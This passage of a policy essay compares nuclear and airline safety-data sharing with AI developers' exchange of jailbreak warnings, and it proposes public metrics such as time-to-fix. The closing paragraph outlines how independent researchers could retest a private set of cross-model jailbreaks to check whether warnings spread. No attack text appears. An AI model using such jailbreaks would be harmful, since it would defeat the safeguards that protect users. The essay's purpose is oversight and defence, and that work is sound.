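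Members may not pass INPO's review reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and are supposed to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that plant staff would otherwise stop speaking frankly. Because the reports are private, the public has to trust that a plant with a poor score is improving.

INPO also runs a system for sharing warnings, with firmer rules than any that AI developers have made public. Utilities must send a first report of the most urgent events within six business days and a complete report of ordinary ones within 90. INPO looks for patterns in these reports and issues its own, ranked in four levels. Members must act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and reviewers check on their next visit whether they did. Under a similar system for AI developers, a competitor's engineer would visit to check whether a previously reported jailbreak still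 worked.

This takes money and people. INPO has an annual budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities. It expected utilities to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

The plants have become much safer over the period. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* reports that every performance indicator kept by INPO and the NRC improved over 20 years, and that the NRC's models show risk falling by a factor of three to seven at a range of representative plants. The institute represents the industry, but the NRC's public ratings also look good, with no reactor in the three worst of its five categories in the 2026 assessments.

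It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC changed its own methods over the same years, equipment improved, and utilities had their own reason to prevent breakdowns, because a plant that avoids them sells more electricity. Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

INPO still sees plenty of room for improvement. *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with the executive who oversees INPO's work with utilities, reports that just under 70% of plants were in the category that needs least attention. INPO wants 90% there by 2030. It also aims to halve, over ten years, the number of events that could lead to something worse, and Place said the industry had beaten its target every year so far.

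According to the same interview, INPO has had more difficulty with the start-ups now designing new kinds of reactor, which compete with each other for investors and want to protect their designs. It is negotiating confidentiality agreements with some of them and has had little contact with others. Utilities in different states can swap maintenance advice without losing customers. INPO's difficulty with the start-ups is a warning for AI developers because they are more like reactor designers, who may be bidding against each other for the same contract.

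Critics also doubt that established companies welcome new ones. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the large utilities control INPO and that it has become a monopoly obsessed with paperwork. According to Devanney, a plant's dues are about as high as its liability insurance premium. An AI body with similar costs would need to charge small developers less, or it would confirm the fear that safety rules restrict competition.

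### Pooled safety data among airlines

American airlines compete much harder than nuclear utilities, but they also pool safety data. Their employees can report mistakes through the Aviation Safety Action Program, and aircraft record thousands of details of each flight. Since the late 2000s, the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has let the airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) search these records together. By 2019 it included 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators, according to NBAA (2019), the business aviation association.

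Pilots and mechanics are willing to report mistakes because doing so gives them some protection from punishment. An official described the principle to NBAA as "fixing the problem and not blaming the messenger". Airlines are willing to take part because analysts remove identifying details and work with combined data, so one airline can't look up another's errors. MITRE, which manages a research centre for the FAA, keeps the data confidential and may use it only for the programme.

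Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* says that the FAA spent about ten years working out these legal protections with airlines and pilots' unions. AI developers spent about a year on their own information-sharing agreement. But that agreement covers what companies tell each other, and nothing public suggests that it protects an engineer who reports a personal mistake.

The pooled data has led to specific changes. NBAA describes one case in which an industry and government safety team used it to develop measures against pilots starting their take-off before setting the aircraft up correctly. In another, the team dealt with aircraft straying from their planned arrival and departure routes. Neither case shows how many accidents the changes prevented.

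The system failed badly on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), found that several databases had contained warnings. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes near the airport in less than five years. Another system showed the two kinds of aircraft passing within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month.

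Nobody connected these warning signs in time. The Army did not take part in ASIAS. The airline did, but it couldn't see the most useful position data, and it often reviewed collision alerts months after they happened. Most helicopter operators didn't know their aircraft were setting off alerts in passenger jets. When one of them found out, it changed its procedures. The FAA had the widest access to the data but also missed the danger. It reviewed 874 automatic reports of possible problems in the area, some from after the accident, and classified none as a near collision. It had also rejected proposals from local controllers to move the helicopter route or mark its danger spots on pilots' charts.

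A promise not to punish staff for raising safety concerns works only if managers keep it. The NTSB also found that some FAA staff feared retaliation despite a reporting system that made this promise.

An AI sharing group could fail in the same ways. It could receive hundreds of warnings with nobody responsible for finding the pattern in them. A developer outside the group, as SpaceXAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), could be involved in repeated near misses without knowing it. The group therefore needs staff who analyse the warnings, a named person at each company who must answer them, and a way to notify affected companies that aren't members.

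### What AI developers lack

As in both industries, an accident at one AI developer can damage all of them. The table compares other conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Airlines | AI developers, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sharing costs commercially | Little, since most serve different areas | Moderate, but the data reveals little about fares or plans | Often high, since the model is both the hazard and the product |
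| Agreed measures of safety | Decades of comparable plant data | Standard flight records | Tests that differ between companies and soon become outdated |
| Cost of a poor result | Higher insurance, pressure from peers, possible suspension | FAA enforcement outside the protected programmes | Mainly reputation |
| Regulator behind the scheme | NRC, which can close a plant | FAA, which can ground an aircraft | State reporting laws and voluntary federal agreements |
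| Central staff | About 375 at INPO | Analysts at the FAA and MITRE | No public figure for the FMF's exchange |

The lack of agreed measures is probably the most serious gap. INPO can compare plants because every station it covers reports the same data. AI developers don't yet agree on how to count a jailbreak, and a company that scores well on one version of a test may do badly on another. Until they do, a score from 1 to 5 would mostly reflect which tests the reviewers chose.

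Insurance would be easier to copy. An insurer that covered several developers could ask for their review results and charge more when the results were bad, which would give the developers' finance departments a reason to care about safety reports. Insurers would first need a rough estimate of the possible losses, and nobody has one for the worst AI accidents.

Developers could adopt the meeting of chief executives almost immediately. Once a year, an outside reviewer could present each company's unresolved safety problems to the heads of all the others, with an antitrust lawyer present and no discussion of products. Few executives would want to explain to competitors why their company had not fixed a flaw reported nearly a year earlier.

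### Whether an industry should police itself

Many people object to AI companies supervising each other. Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and that banks face heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expected the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

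Pay can also give evaluators a conflict of interest. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn that much, the money probably comes from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of it, they may hope for a job there. METR avoids the first conflict by refusing payment from developers, but its staff may still hope to work for one.

INPO partly answers this objection. A reviewer who stands to lose from being lenient is more trustworthy than one who merely has no connection to the company. Utilities pay for INPO and supply many of its reviewers, but those reviewers have a reason to be strict, since a serious accident at another company's plant could close their own. The insurer also loses money if it believes a flattering report.

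But INPO works alongside a regulator that inspects the same plants, publishes its own ratings of them and can shut them down, so INPO's example isn't evidence that an industry will behave well without the law.

The best argument for voluntary bodies is that they can start sooner. In mid-September 2026, Claims Journal wrote that Congress had a slim chance of passing any AI proposal before the end of the year, and President Trump was dismissing fears of catastrophe as "a hoax". By then, FMF members had been exchanging warnings for over a year. Companies need to fix a new jailbreak within a week of its discovery, and they already know whom to call. A voluntary body can also try out reporting forms and deadlines that lawmakers later adopt.

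Speed is a less persuasive reason to let companies judge whether their own models are safe enough to release, because that decision affects the public and a lenient verdict could help the industry argue that it needs no law. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face this problem from the start if it launches without government oversight.

INPO's duty to the regulator suggests a fair compromise. If a voluntary AI body learns that a member has failed to report an incident covered by California or New York law, it should give the member a short deadline to report it, and tell the state itself if the member doesn't. Members could still exchange warnings in private, but they couldn't use the group to hide an offence. If members refuse such a rule, Karpf's suspicion of the body is justified.

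Government oversight isn't a guarantee either. Before the Washington collision, the FAA had the data, the legal power to act and direct warnings from its own controllers, but it didn't prevent the crash. Outsiders need a way to judge whether a sharing scheme works, whoever runs it.

### Signs an outsider can check

The FMF could publish four figures every year that would tell the public a good deal about how well its exchange works.

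The total number of items shared is of little use alone because it doesn't show how evenly members contribute. If six members send 120 warnings in a year, each may have sent 20, or one may have sent 115 and the others one each. The second pattern suggests free riding. The group should therefore also publish how many members sent at least one serious warning and how many warnings recipients could reproduce. Rating each item by severity would stop companies from improving their numbers with trivial jailbreaks.

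Time to fix should be measured from when the first member notices a flaw, so that it includes delays before the warning is sent, such as three weeks of legal review. The measure should also include flaws that nobody has fixed. Suppose members receive warnings about 100 flaws, fix 60 of them, typically in five days, and leave 40 open after three months. Averaging only the completed fixes would make the members look very fast. The share of all flaws fixed within 30 days, which can't exceed 60% here, is a much more accurate measure.

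A review scheme should report how many reviews it carried out and how many found a serious problem. It can do this without naming member companies, just as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations discloses what share of plants needs the least attention. AI models regularly surprise their developers, so if two years of reviews produce no serious finding, the reviewers are probably too lenient or their tests too easy.

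The group should publish its penalties for members in advance, from a formal warning to suspension, and report how often it has used each. A total of zero could mean that everyone behaved well or that nobody enforced the rules, and the group's other figures can help show which. For example, if 15 serious flaws stayed open past their deadline and no member received even a warning, the group isn't enforcing the deadline.

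An outside evaluator could also measure honesty directly. Suppose evaluators working inside member companies learn of 12 serious flaws in a year that would probably affect competitors. A month after learning of each flaw, they could check whether the company had shared it. If companies shared nine, the group would know that they withheld a quarter of the important warnings. Members would also know that someone may notice if they hold back, which raises the chance of getting caught in the free-rider calculation. The evaluators would need permission to report the number, which today's confidentiality agreements may not give them.

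Independent researchers can test whether developers warn each other about jailbreaks without waiting for the companies to publish anything. They can keep a private set of jailbreaks that work on several developers' models. When one developer blocks an attack, the researchers can try it on the others' models that day and again after 30 days. If most attacks have stopped working everywhere by the second test, warnings are probably getting through, though some developers may have found the flaws themselves. If most attacks still work on half of the companies' models, either nobody warned those companies or they didn't act.
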